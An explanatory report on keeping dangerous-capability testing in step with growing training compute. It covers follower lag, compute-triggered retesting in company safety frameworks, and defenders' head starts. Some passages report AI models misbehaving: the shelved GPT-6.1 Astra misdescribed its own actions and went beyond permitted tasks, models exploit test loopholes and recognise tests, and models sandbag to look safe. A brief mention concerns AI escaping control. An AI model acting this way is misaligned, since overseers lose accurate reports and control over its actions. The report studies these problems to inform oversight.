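# Keeping AI evaluation in step with growing training compute and cheaper hardware

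## Training compute, falling costs, and the time before others catch up

Companies train the leading AI models on specialized chips, and the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is its *training compute*. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and the amount used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Meanwhile, chips do more work per dollar and training methods waste less of it, so the cost of reproducing any given ability keeps falling. If only one company can afford to build a model with a certain ability this year, a mid-sized firm can build one a few years later, and a university group a few years after that.

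This is a worry only for the few abilities that could do severe harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into computer networks or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. Once a leading company's model has such an ability, governments and companies have limited time to notice it, decide what to do, and act before people nobody supervises have it too.

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. A *follower* is anyone who reaches a capability after the first developer, whether a rival company, a state, a university or a criminal group. A follower's *lag* is the time between the first developer having a capability and the follower having it, whether by training, copying or downloading a model. The lag varies between followers and is short for rich ones. Researchers use the term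 *adaptation buffer* for the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when society still has time to prepare.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Some evaluations are sets of expert questions on subjects such as virology. Others give the model a task, such as getting into a simulated company network, and record how far it gets. In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model's help, and another attempts it with only a resource such as internet search. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helps.

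Developers run many of these tests themselves before release, and a good number have tied the results to written commitments. Twelve companies published or updated such safety frameworks in 2025 (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). That year, several developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, also test models, usually by arrangement with the developer. Governments have their own testing bodies, chiefly the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

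All of them draw on *evaluation capacity*, the limited stock of skilled people, good tests, computing power, access to models and time. A test reaches *saturation* when leading models score so high that it no longer tells them apart or rules anything out, and somebody then has to write a harder one. Even a new test can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform before release and how useful or risky they turn out to be in practice, and they report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

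Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, so lawmakers have looked for something they can measure earlier. Several rules therefore use a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which the rule applies to a model or its developer. A fixed threshold is poorly suited to the growth rates described below.

### How fast compute grows and costs fall

The usual figures come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, updated on November 5, 2026. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% range 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, its GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that those runs cost $2 million, $40 million and $500 million in 2023 dollars. These are outside estimates because developers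 have mostly stopped publishing such details.

The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5x a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that this is the average since 2020, and that the lower figure also in use, 2.4x, is the average since 2016. At the faster rate, a single run would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

*Price-performance*, the computing power that a dollar spent on chips buys, has improved by about 1.49x a year (90% range 1.36x to 1.66x). Epoch AI estimated this from the AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, dividing their total rated computing power by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. The improvement was uneven, since price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled within a year or so as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. The estimate uses purchase prices, which may not move with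 the rental prices that many smaller developers pay.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Spending grows 3.5x a year and chips improve 1.49x a year, which together give about 5.2x more compute a year, close to the 5x that Epoch AI observes.

It is less clear whether this growth can last. Some of the extra money has paid for longer training runs, and Epoch AI finds that their length has grown 1.4x a year. It expects run lengths to reach a sensible maximum of about nine months around 2027, because beyond that developers would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. Even without longer runs, the computing power used by a single frontier run grows about 3.6x a year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold grows only 2.5x. A single run cannot keep taking a bigger share of the world's chips indefinitely. *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that frontier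 growth may already be slowing as power, capital and data run short, while Epoch AI's dashboard projects that the trends will continue through 2030.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The standard account of how falling costs spread capabilities comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. It has two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars, and the price-performance of hardware converts the dollars into a budget of *b* operations:

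b = f_h(i)

The efficiency of the developer's algorithms then converts the operations into performance *p*, meaning some technical score such as accuracy on a set of test images:

p = f_a(b)

Put together, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, so the same investment yields higher performance each year.

On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, a year of progress moves the whole curve up and to the left. This has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that everyone gets higher performance from a given investment. The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, falling by a factor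 of about 3.8 a year.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors: a frontier developer, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. An actor gains a capability when performance crosses some threshold. The frontier developer reaches dangerous capability X first. By the time the mid-sized company reaches X, the frontier developer has reached Y, which is more dangerous still. The individual reaches X later again. The largest spenders therefore encounter each new danger first and stay ahead, even though everything they discover eventually spreads. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the interval before many less wealthy groups can reproduce a capability, and they expect it to be short.

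The example relies on three simplifications that are later dropped: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and nobody can use a model they did not train. In reality, leading companies have raised their budgets much faster than others. They also keep their best algorithms secret, and some design their own chips, which widens their lead. However, some developers publish their trained models, and spies or thieves may steal others. Danger usually starts with the biggest spenders, but there are exceptions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed roughly 3,000 times less training compute than GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues note that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon.

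### Deriving the lag

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves without numbers. With a few growth rates the same reasoning gives an actual waiting time.

Let *F* be the cost of the first training run to produce some capability, and *B* the most a follower can spend on a run. Let *h* be the yearly factor by which price-performance grows. Let *a* be *software progress*, the yearly factor by which better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a fixed capability. After one year a repeat of the run needs *a* times fewer operations, and each operation costs *h* times less, so the bill is F/(h × a). After *t* years it is F/(h × a)ᵗ. The follower can afford the run once that bill has come down to B. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

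lag = ln(F/B) / ln(h × a)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a first run cost $1 billion and a follower has $10 million. If *h* is 1.49 and *a* is 3, the cost of the run falls by a factor of 1.49 × 3 = 4.47 each year, to $224 million after one year, $50 million after two and $11 million after three. It reaches $10 million after ln(100)/ln(4.47), or about 3.1 years. The value of 3 for *a* is Epoch AI's median, but *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that published estimates range from 3x to 60x a year.

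Because of the logarithm, rough budget figures are good enough. A follower with ten times the money waits only a year and a half less. Cost estimates for the same training run can differ a good deal. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost $40 million, counting only the share of the chips' working life that the run used up, while Pilz and colleagues cite a press figure of up to $100 million. An error of that size in F shifts the lag by about seven months. Across the 90% range for *h*, the lag varies only from 2.9 to 3.3 years.

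The result is the date when a follower can pay for the computing. Catching up takes longer, because a follower must also pay research staff and spend months on training. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, and their salaries do not fall 4.47x a year as the cost of computing does.

A government can use only part of the lag before others catch up, because the lag starts when the first model has the capability, whether or not anyone has noticed. If evaluators take six months to find the capability and lawmakers take two years to respond, a lag of 3.1 years leaves about seven months to put the response into practice.

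### When the frontier keeps moving

The calculation so far holds frontier spending fixed. If that spending instead grows 3.5x a year, next year's leading run will cost 3.5 × F. A follower whose budget stays at B will have to wait ln(3.5)/ln(4.47), or 0.84, years longer to afford that run than to afford this year's. The wait for the following year's leading run will be another 0.84 years longer.

| Follower's fixed budget | Wait for this year's frontier ($1 billion run) | Wait for next year's ($3.5 billion) | Wait for the year after's ($12.3 billion) |
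|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.6 years | 5.4 years | 6.3 years |
| $10 million | 3.1 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| $100 million | 1.5 years | 2.4 years | 3.2 years |

The 0.84-year figure depends on how fast spending grows. A November 2026 note in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Those totals cover more than training, but if frontier runs grew at the same rates, the figure would be 0.93 years at 4x and 0.73 years at 3x.

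Heavier spending by frontier developers lengthens the time before others catch up, because it brings forward the day a capability X first exists. It has less effect on when someone with $10 million can train a model with X, which depends on how good chips and algorithms have become, though frontier spending does pay for some of those improvements. The world therefore gets earlier warning of a danger that was coming anyway. The warning helps only if someone is testing frontier models when the capability appears, and there will be more to test each year. *Effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from software progress since some reference date, grows about 15x a year at the frontier (5x from training compute and 3x from software), against 4.5x for a follower on a fixed budget.

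A longer wait does not have to mean a wider gap in ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from nearly the same inputs: 1.4x a year for hardware, 2.8x for software and 3.57x for frontier spending. But they ask how much better the leader's model is at any given moment. Their yardstick is loss, the error a language model makes in predicting text, which falls with effective compute C according to

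L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The small exponent means that each further tenfold increase in compute removes less error than the one before. Suppose a leader and a follower both start with $1,000 and the follower never spends more. With these values, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years, to about 0.20, and then narrows to about 0.09 by year ten, even though the leader is then spending over 300,000 times as much as the follower. Over the same ten years, the follower's lag grows from nothing to more than nine years, but its loss ends up not much worse than the leader's.

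That would be alarming if dangerous abilities tracked loss, but it is far from clear that they do. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that their result carries over to models that learn by trial and error or from data generated by other models, methods that have become a large part of how developers improve their models. A small difference in average error can also hide a large difference in a narrow skill. The lag avoids this problem because it measures how much later a follower reaches one fixed capability. Its main weakness is the assumption that the follower trains alone, from scratch, on a fixed budget.

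### What shortens the wait

Few followers are so badly placed. Faster progress in chips or software shortens every wait at once: with software progress at 6x a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the 3.1 years become 2.1. A growing budget works the same way. If the follower's spending rises by a factor *g* each year, then *g* joins *h* and *a* in the formula:

lag = ln(F/B) / ln(h × a × g)

A follower that doubles its budget every year therefore also waits 2.1 years. But to keep the lag from growing with each new frontier model, it has to raise its spending as fast as the leaders do, by 3.5x a year.

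Followers can also rent chips instead of buying them. The formula counts the cost of chips only for the months a run takes. That cost is realistic for a developer that rents from a cloud provider, but much too low for one that has to build a data center. Epoch AI estimates that the top developers together used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, though this estimate doesn't show who can get access to the rest.

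*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it reaches similar ability with less compute. If distillation cut the compute needed for some capability to a tenth, the starting cost would be lower and the example follower would wait 1.5 years instead of 3.1. A frontier developer that sells access to its model may be helping others catch up, because they can train on its outputs.

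The largest reduction comes from *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A follower who downloads one pays nothing for training, and the lag is the time until somebody publishes a good enough model. That can be far shorter than three years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones in cyber skills in October 2026. Theft of a model's parameters could cut the lag to almost nothing, at least for the thief, and like publication it can't be undone.

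Frontier compute grows 5x a year, the price of a given capability falls perhaps 4.5x a year, and a single open-weight release can let others catch up overnight. People disagree about what should set the pace of testing and rule-making. One proposal is to run a new round of tests each time compute has grown by a set amount. Another is for governments to closely track how far ahead frontier developers are and use that lead time to prepare. Some people would rather slow the spread of capabilities by controlling chips and large training runs, so that tests and laws have less to keep up with. Others think training compute is such a poor guide to danger that nobody should set a timetable by it.

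## First view: test again each time compute grows by a set amount

More compute generally makes models more capable, so a developer can schedule its tests by compute. It picks a multiple, say four, and reruns its dangerous-capability evaluations whenever its newest model has used four times the compute of the last one it tested.

This approach is attractive partly because a company knows months ahead when the next tests are due. Before a training run starts, the company decides how much compute to use, and it can count the operations as the run proceeds. It can also stop the run partway through if the results are bad, which it couldn't do if it tested only the finished model.

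Compute also predicts general capability fairly well. Loss falls along a smooth curve as effective compute rises, and Bengio and colleagues report that larger initial training runs still produce better models, although a growing share of the gains now comes from work done afterwards. Evaluators can use the curve to predict roughly when a model will be much better than its predecessor, though not which abilities it will gain. That makes a large predicted improvement a sensible time to test for new abilities.

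The schedule also adjusts to the pace of AI development. Tests come sooner when spending jumps or training methods improve, and nobody has to decide to shorten the interval, as they would with an annual audit.

### The first triggers

Early company safety frameworks included triggers of this kind. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023 and later compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these frameworks, Anthropic (2023) committed to test its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also promised tests every three months, to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. If a model reached the warning level before the necessary security was in place, Anthropic would pause training. If a model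 had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down its weights (the trained parameters) and consider deleting them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a smaller multiple. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, often enough to catch any real change in capability, and in particular after any major algorithmic breakthrough or any increase in effective compute of more than 2x. It also planned to forecast risks, because some safeguards take a long time to build.

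In May 2024 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set a looser target of testing at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company roughly estimated that a 6x increase meant a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

All three companies chose effective compute over a plain count of operations so that the measure would include better algorithms. But effective compute is harder to measure. Anthropic proposed to infer it from results such as loss. If a new model predicts text as well as the old methods would have with four times the compute, that counts as a 4x increase. A company can work this out from its own experiments, but an outsider who knows only the size of the run can't check the company's figure.

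### How often a trigger fires

Let *m* be the trigger's multiple and *G* the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. The average time between tests, in months, is

interval = 12 × ln(m) / ln(G)

At the current G of about 15, a 2x trigger means a new test about every three months, a 4x trigger about every six months, and a 6x trigger about every eight months.

The weak point in that 15 is its figure of 3x a year for software progress. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of about 10x a year when training after the main run is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

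| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | 2x trigger | 4x trigger | 6x trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 3x | 15x | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 10x | 50x | 2.1 months | 4.3 months | 5.5 months |
| 50x | 250x | 1.5 months | 3.0 months | 3.9 months |

So Anthropic's original three-month limit would usually have prompted a new test before compute had grown 4x, even though the 4x multiple received so much attention.

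The tests are also spaced unevenly, which the averages don't show. Suppose a developer has just tested one model and spends nine months training a successor with 15 times the effective compute, which builds up at a steady rate. A developer who followed only the 4x rule would test once, after 2.4 months, and not again while effective compute nearly quadrupled. The next trigger, at 16x, lies just beyond the end of the run. A 2x rule would require tests after 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 months, but none in the last four months. Developers who use a compute trigger therefore also need to test before release.

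### The safety margin

A model could pass one test comfortably and become dangerous well before the next. To prevent this, developers set the warning threshold below the capability level they consider dangerous, and the gap between the two is the safety margin. Anthropic aimed for a margin of 6x in effective compute, wider than the 4x interval between its tests.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and the alarm is set at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units passes. The next test, at 39.6 units, sets off the alarm, and compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue during testing. At 15x growth a year, the margin lasts 1.8 months. In the nine-month run described above, it lasts only about five weeks, which is tight given Anthropic's warning that serious evaluations can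 take a long time.

Google DeepMind's margin and testing interval were both at least 6x. A model just below the alarm level in one round of tests could therefore be almost exactly at the danger level by the next. That would leave no time to run the tests unless the company had set the alarm lower than it promised.

Deciding which test score corresponds to being 6x short of danger is harder than the arithmetic. To test whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help, Anthropic planned tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks set off the alarm. Anthropic chose one half to provide the margin. That choice is cautious, but the test doesn't show that a model passing half the tasks is 6x, rather than 2x or 20x, away from the real danger.

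### What the companies do now

Anthropic dropped the 6x margin in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. The same revision kept the 4x trigger but lengthened the fine-tuning interval from three months to six, because the three-month schedule had pushed staff to put frequent testing ahead of making the evaluations thorough and improving them.

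Anthropic has since dropped the 4x trigger too. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since July, instead requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These deadlines apply to publishing analyses, so when to run the tests is largely a matter of judgement.

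At today's pace, this may make less difference than it seems. If effective compute grows 15x a year, it grows 3.9x in six months, so the six-month maximum gap between Risk Reports is about as tight as the old trigger. The two would differ more if progress sped up. Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years of gains in one, which would turn 15x a year into 225x. The old trigger would then have fired every three months, while a six-month gap between reports would span a 15x increase. Anthropic would rely on its staff to notice the change and publish an extra analysis.

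Google DeepMind has dropped its multiple as well. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. For later versions, staff look at things like the model's size and benchmark scores, and repeat the full assessment if they find new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for safety. The company still keeps a safety margin, but no longer defines it with a number. It sets alarms meant to go off before a danger level is reached, and may test more often if progress is reducing the margin. It explains in general terms that the science of risk assessment is still developing, so some of the analysis will be subjective.

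OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to deployments. OpenAI said that advances in reasoning could now unlock new abilities with less training, so it was releasing better models more often. It wanted quick tests that could keep up with the releases, and occasional slower, deeper ones to check that the quick tests were still valid. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

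Anthropic found a fixed schedule too demanding to do well, whereas OpenAI's point about reasoning suggests that a trigger based on the size of training runs would prompt tests too rarely. Effective compute ought to capture the gains from reasoning in principle, but only if the developer measures them promptly, which already involves much of the work of testing the model.

Anthropic now says it can't commit on its own to everything it recommends for the industry, because a developer that paused alone might give the lead to less careful rivals. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* likewise allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The multiples would have faced the same competitive pressure if they had survived.

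### Test results that stopped a release

There is good evidence that test results can change what a company does. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

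Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, and that some of its problems came from the same persistence. It would continue without asking, sometimes using outside tools when that was unsafe. OpenAI dropped the launch but said it would keep refining the underlying model.

This is encouraging but incomplete evidence for the first view. A company with a commercial reason to release a model held it back because of test results. But the tests focused more on the model's behavior than on its capabilities, and they were prompted by a planned release rather than by a set increase in compute.

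An earlier episode is closer to what the triggers were for, because the tests came during development, early enough to affect how staff handled the model. In August, preliminary results for an upcoming model called Astra were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. The company then paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Again, OpenAI did not attribute the timing of the tests to a compute trigger.

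In both cases OpenAI made the decision itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but argues that a private firm shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The history of the multiples strengthens that argument, since a company that sets its own rule for when to retest can also remove it.

### When there is no good test to run

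The main objection is that a trigger helps only if a usable test exists when it fires. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that designing such tests was still a young field and that it did not expect its own to be comprehensive. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has since become harder, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in the tests. If the only available test is saturated, evaluators learn nothing new by running it more often.

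A sudden jump in ability is another problem. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, about the company's first framework, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned that OpenAI might fail to anticipate what was coming in exactly the most dangerous situations, when something discontinuous happens. Any fixed safety margin works only if abilities grow gradually enough for tests to detect them before they become dangerous.

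Supporters can answer that much of this depends on preparation. Anthropic's first policy allowed for a quick multiple-choice test at each trigger, with slower and more thorough tests only for models that did well on it. It also required the company to define the tests for the next level of danger before training models at the current one, so the tests would have existed before anyone needed them. Anthropic dropped this requirement in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels and that the rule added needless complexity.

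A better reply is to treat an inconclusive test as a warning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under such a rule, a developer whose test is inconclusive has to add safeguards or hold the model back, which gives it a reason to pay for a better test. The drawback is that if no test can ever show that a model is below the threshold, the precautions become permanent and the testing schedule no longer matters.

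The rule also depends on knowing that a test was inconclusive. A model that deliberately does badly can produce a result that looks reassuring. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls this sandbagging and proposes either drawing out the model's full ability or assuming a cautious upper limit on it. Both remedies require someone to suspect that the model was holding back.

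## Second view: watch the leading developers and use their lead to prepare

The largest spenders on compute usually reach a dangerous capability first, and others follow as costs fall. Supporters of the second view conclude that governments should test the few leading developers closely, require them to give early warning of what they find, and use the time before others catch up to build defenses. They value a test result mainly as a forecast of what many more people will soon be able to do.

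Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require leading developers to share information about their models with selected agencies. After a warning, governments could restrict the materials an attacker would need and pay the same developers to build defensive tools.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, made the best-known case for this view in 2025. Toner separates two kinds of policy target. A government can track how close anyone is to human-level AI by watching the few largest training runs, but to stop novices from hacking the power grid, it has to restrict a fixed capability that more people can afford every year.

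Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls have been difficult even though the weapons depend on a scarce material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

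Toner therefore treats the lag as an adaptation buffer, to be used while it lasts. Developers can lengthen it by delaying the open release of new capabilities, and evaluators can lengthen it by forecasting those capabilities better, so that work on defenses starts sooner. Toner supports both, and opposes only the hope of keeping a fixed capability from everyone indefinitely.

### What to do with the time

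Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the fullest account of what preparing involves. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability while taking its spread as given. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Developers and regulators usually work on the first two steps, and adaptation covers the other three.

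A terrorist group might use AI to attack a power grid. Governments can make the attempt harder or riskier, for instance through agreements to track and prosecute such groups (avoidance). Grid operators can use AI to find and repair weaknesses so that the attack fails (defense). If it succeeds, hospitals with backup power and engineers who have practiced restarting the grid can limit the damage (remedy). Many of these measures don't require AI, so they don't depend on the leading developers keeping their lead.

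Bernardi and colleagues want governments to run this as a continuous cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they work. They acknowledge that it can be slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood, whereas an adaptation buffer may last months.

Toner has similar doubts, and says the buffers might be too short to prevent a catastrophe if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

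### How long a leader's advantage lasts

Some of these defenses rely on the defender having better AI than the attacker. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether this advantage lasts depends on how one measures ability. The paper extends Gundlach and colleagues' result that the gap in loss eventually narrows.

Suppose a leader and a follower both start with effective compute C₀. The leader's grows by a factor *b* each year, and the follower's by a smaller factor *a*, because the follower's budget is fixed. If P(C) is the performance that effective compute C produces, then after *t* years

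gap = P(C₀ × bᵗ) − P(C₀ × aᵗ)

Some measures are bounded. A test score, for example, can't exceed 100%, so the leader's score rises more slowly near that limit and the follower catches up. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero on every bounded measure, if the measure is smooth and extra compute never lowers it.

Other measures have no ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete. For these, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. On that scale the gap settles at

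ln(ln b / ln a)

With the growth rates used earlier, 15x a year for the leader and 4.5x for the follower, the gap in log log C is about 0.59 and never closes. Some gap in a measure remains in the long run if the measure grows at least as fast as log log C, and disappears if it grows more slowly. (The proof also assumes that the measure's slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.) Log log C grows very slowly, rising by just 0.69 when a model's compute is squared, so most open-ended measures that people care about probably grow at least as fast.

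The same ability can produce both results. Fogelson and colleagues use METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Their leader and follower both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023, and the follower then moves along the same path at about 55% of the leader's speed. The figures below come from their constants, which they offer as a stylized illustration, not a forecast.

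| Years since start | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Follower's success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |

On the one-hour task, the gap in success rate peaks at about 34 percentage points in the fourth year and falls to 3 points by the tenth, while the gap in task length keeps growing.

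A danger threshold works like the one-hour task. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once its time horizon passes 11 hours. The leader reaches that point after four years and the follower after a little over seven. By then the leader can handle tasks of more than 500 hours, but that doesn't help the people the follower's model can now harm, because the follower has everything an attack requires. So a danger with a fixed threshold spreads even when ability has no ceiling and the leader never loses its lead.

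Chess shows both patterns. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so superhuman play is available to anyone who has one, but the best engines on the best hardware still beat the phone.

A defender's lead is therefore worth most in a live contest, where each side's AI has to beat the other's. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that the speed of an attack and its ability to adapt to active defenders may be open-ended in this way. Pilz and colleagues note that even if the two sides' abilities converge, a leader with more computing power can run more copies of its model. Neither advantage protects a neglected server that any attacker above a certain skill can breach, so somebody has to fix the server before that skill spreads.

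Fogelson and colleagues also warn that attack and defense may require different skills, so a better model is not automatically a better defender. Their theorem describes the long run, and the leader's advantage may grow for years before then.

### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave this approach its first large trial. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public and gave it first to organizations that maintain important software, in an effort named Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page also reports over 40 other organizations and up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)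 announced about 150 more participants in June.

Anthropic described the release as a race against the spread of such capabilities. Logan Graham, who leads its frontier red team, said the world had to prepare for them to be broadly available in 6, 12 or 24 months, as quoted in The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*.

By May 22 the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code and are often maintained by volunteers. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the scan's most serious candidate flaws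 and found that about 91% were real.

Fixing the open-source flaws went badly. By that date, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It was early, since the custom is to allow 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

In later figures, Anthropic counted 1,596 disclosed flaws of all severities and 97 patches on May 22, according to the security site Openwall (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and 629 confirmed patches by the end of November. The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws still waiting for a patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

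Critics count fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 reported findings. That comparison is harsh, because nobody had yet confirmed most of those findings or sent them to a maintainer. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the roughly 5,100 valid flaws that maintainers had received. Anthropic's higher figure may include fixes that are missing from the ledger, since maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word because it refused to release details. On any of these counts, most of the reported open-source flaws remained open after seven months.

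Checking reports is part of the problem. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real but low-severity ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

Organizations with paid staff and control over their own code did far better. Business customers used a public Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The head start helped organizations that could act on it, so a government that wanted to get more out of the next one would do better to pay for maintainers and reviewers than for more scanning.

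So far attackers have made little use of the security flaws that AI helps find. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or most of the flaws may never have been very useful to attackers.

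### How soon others came close

Within weeks, Anthropic was no longer the only developer at the front. By May, UK AISI had found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend in cyber skills, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026). OpenAI also limited its security version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to security professionals, so the head start now depended on both companies restricting access.

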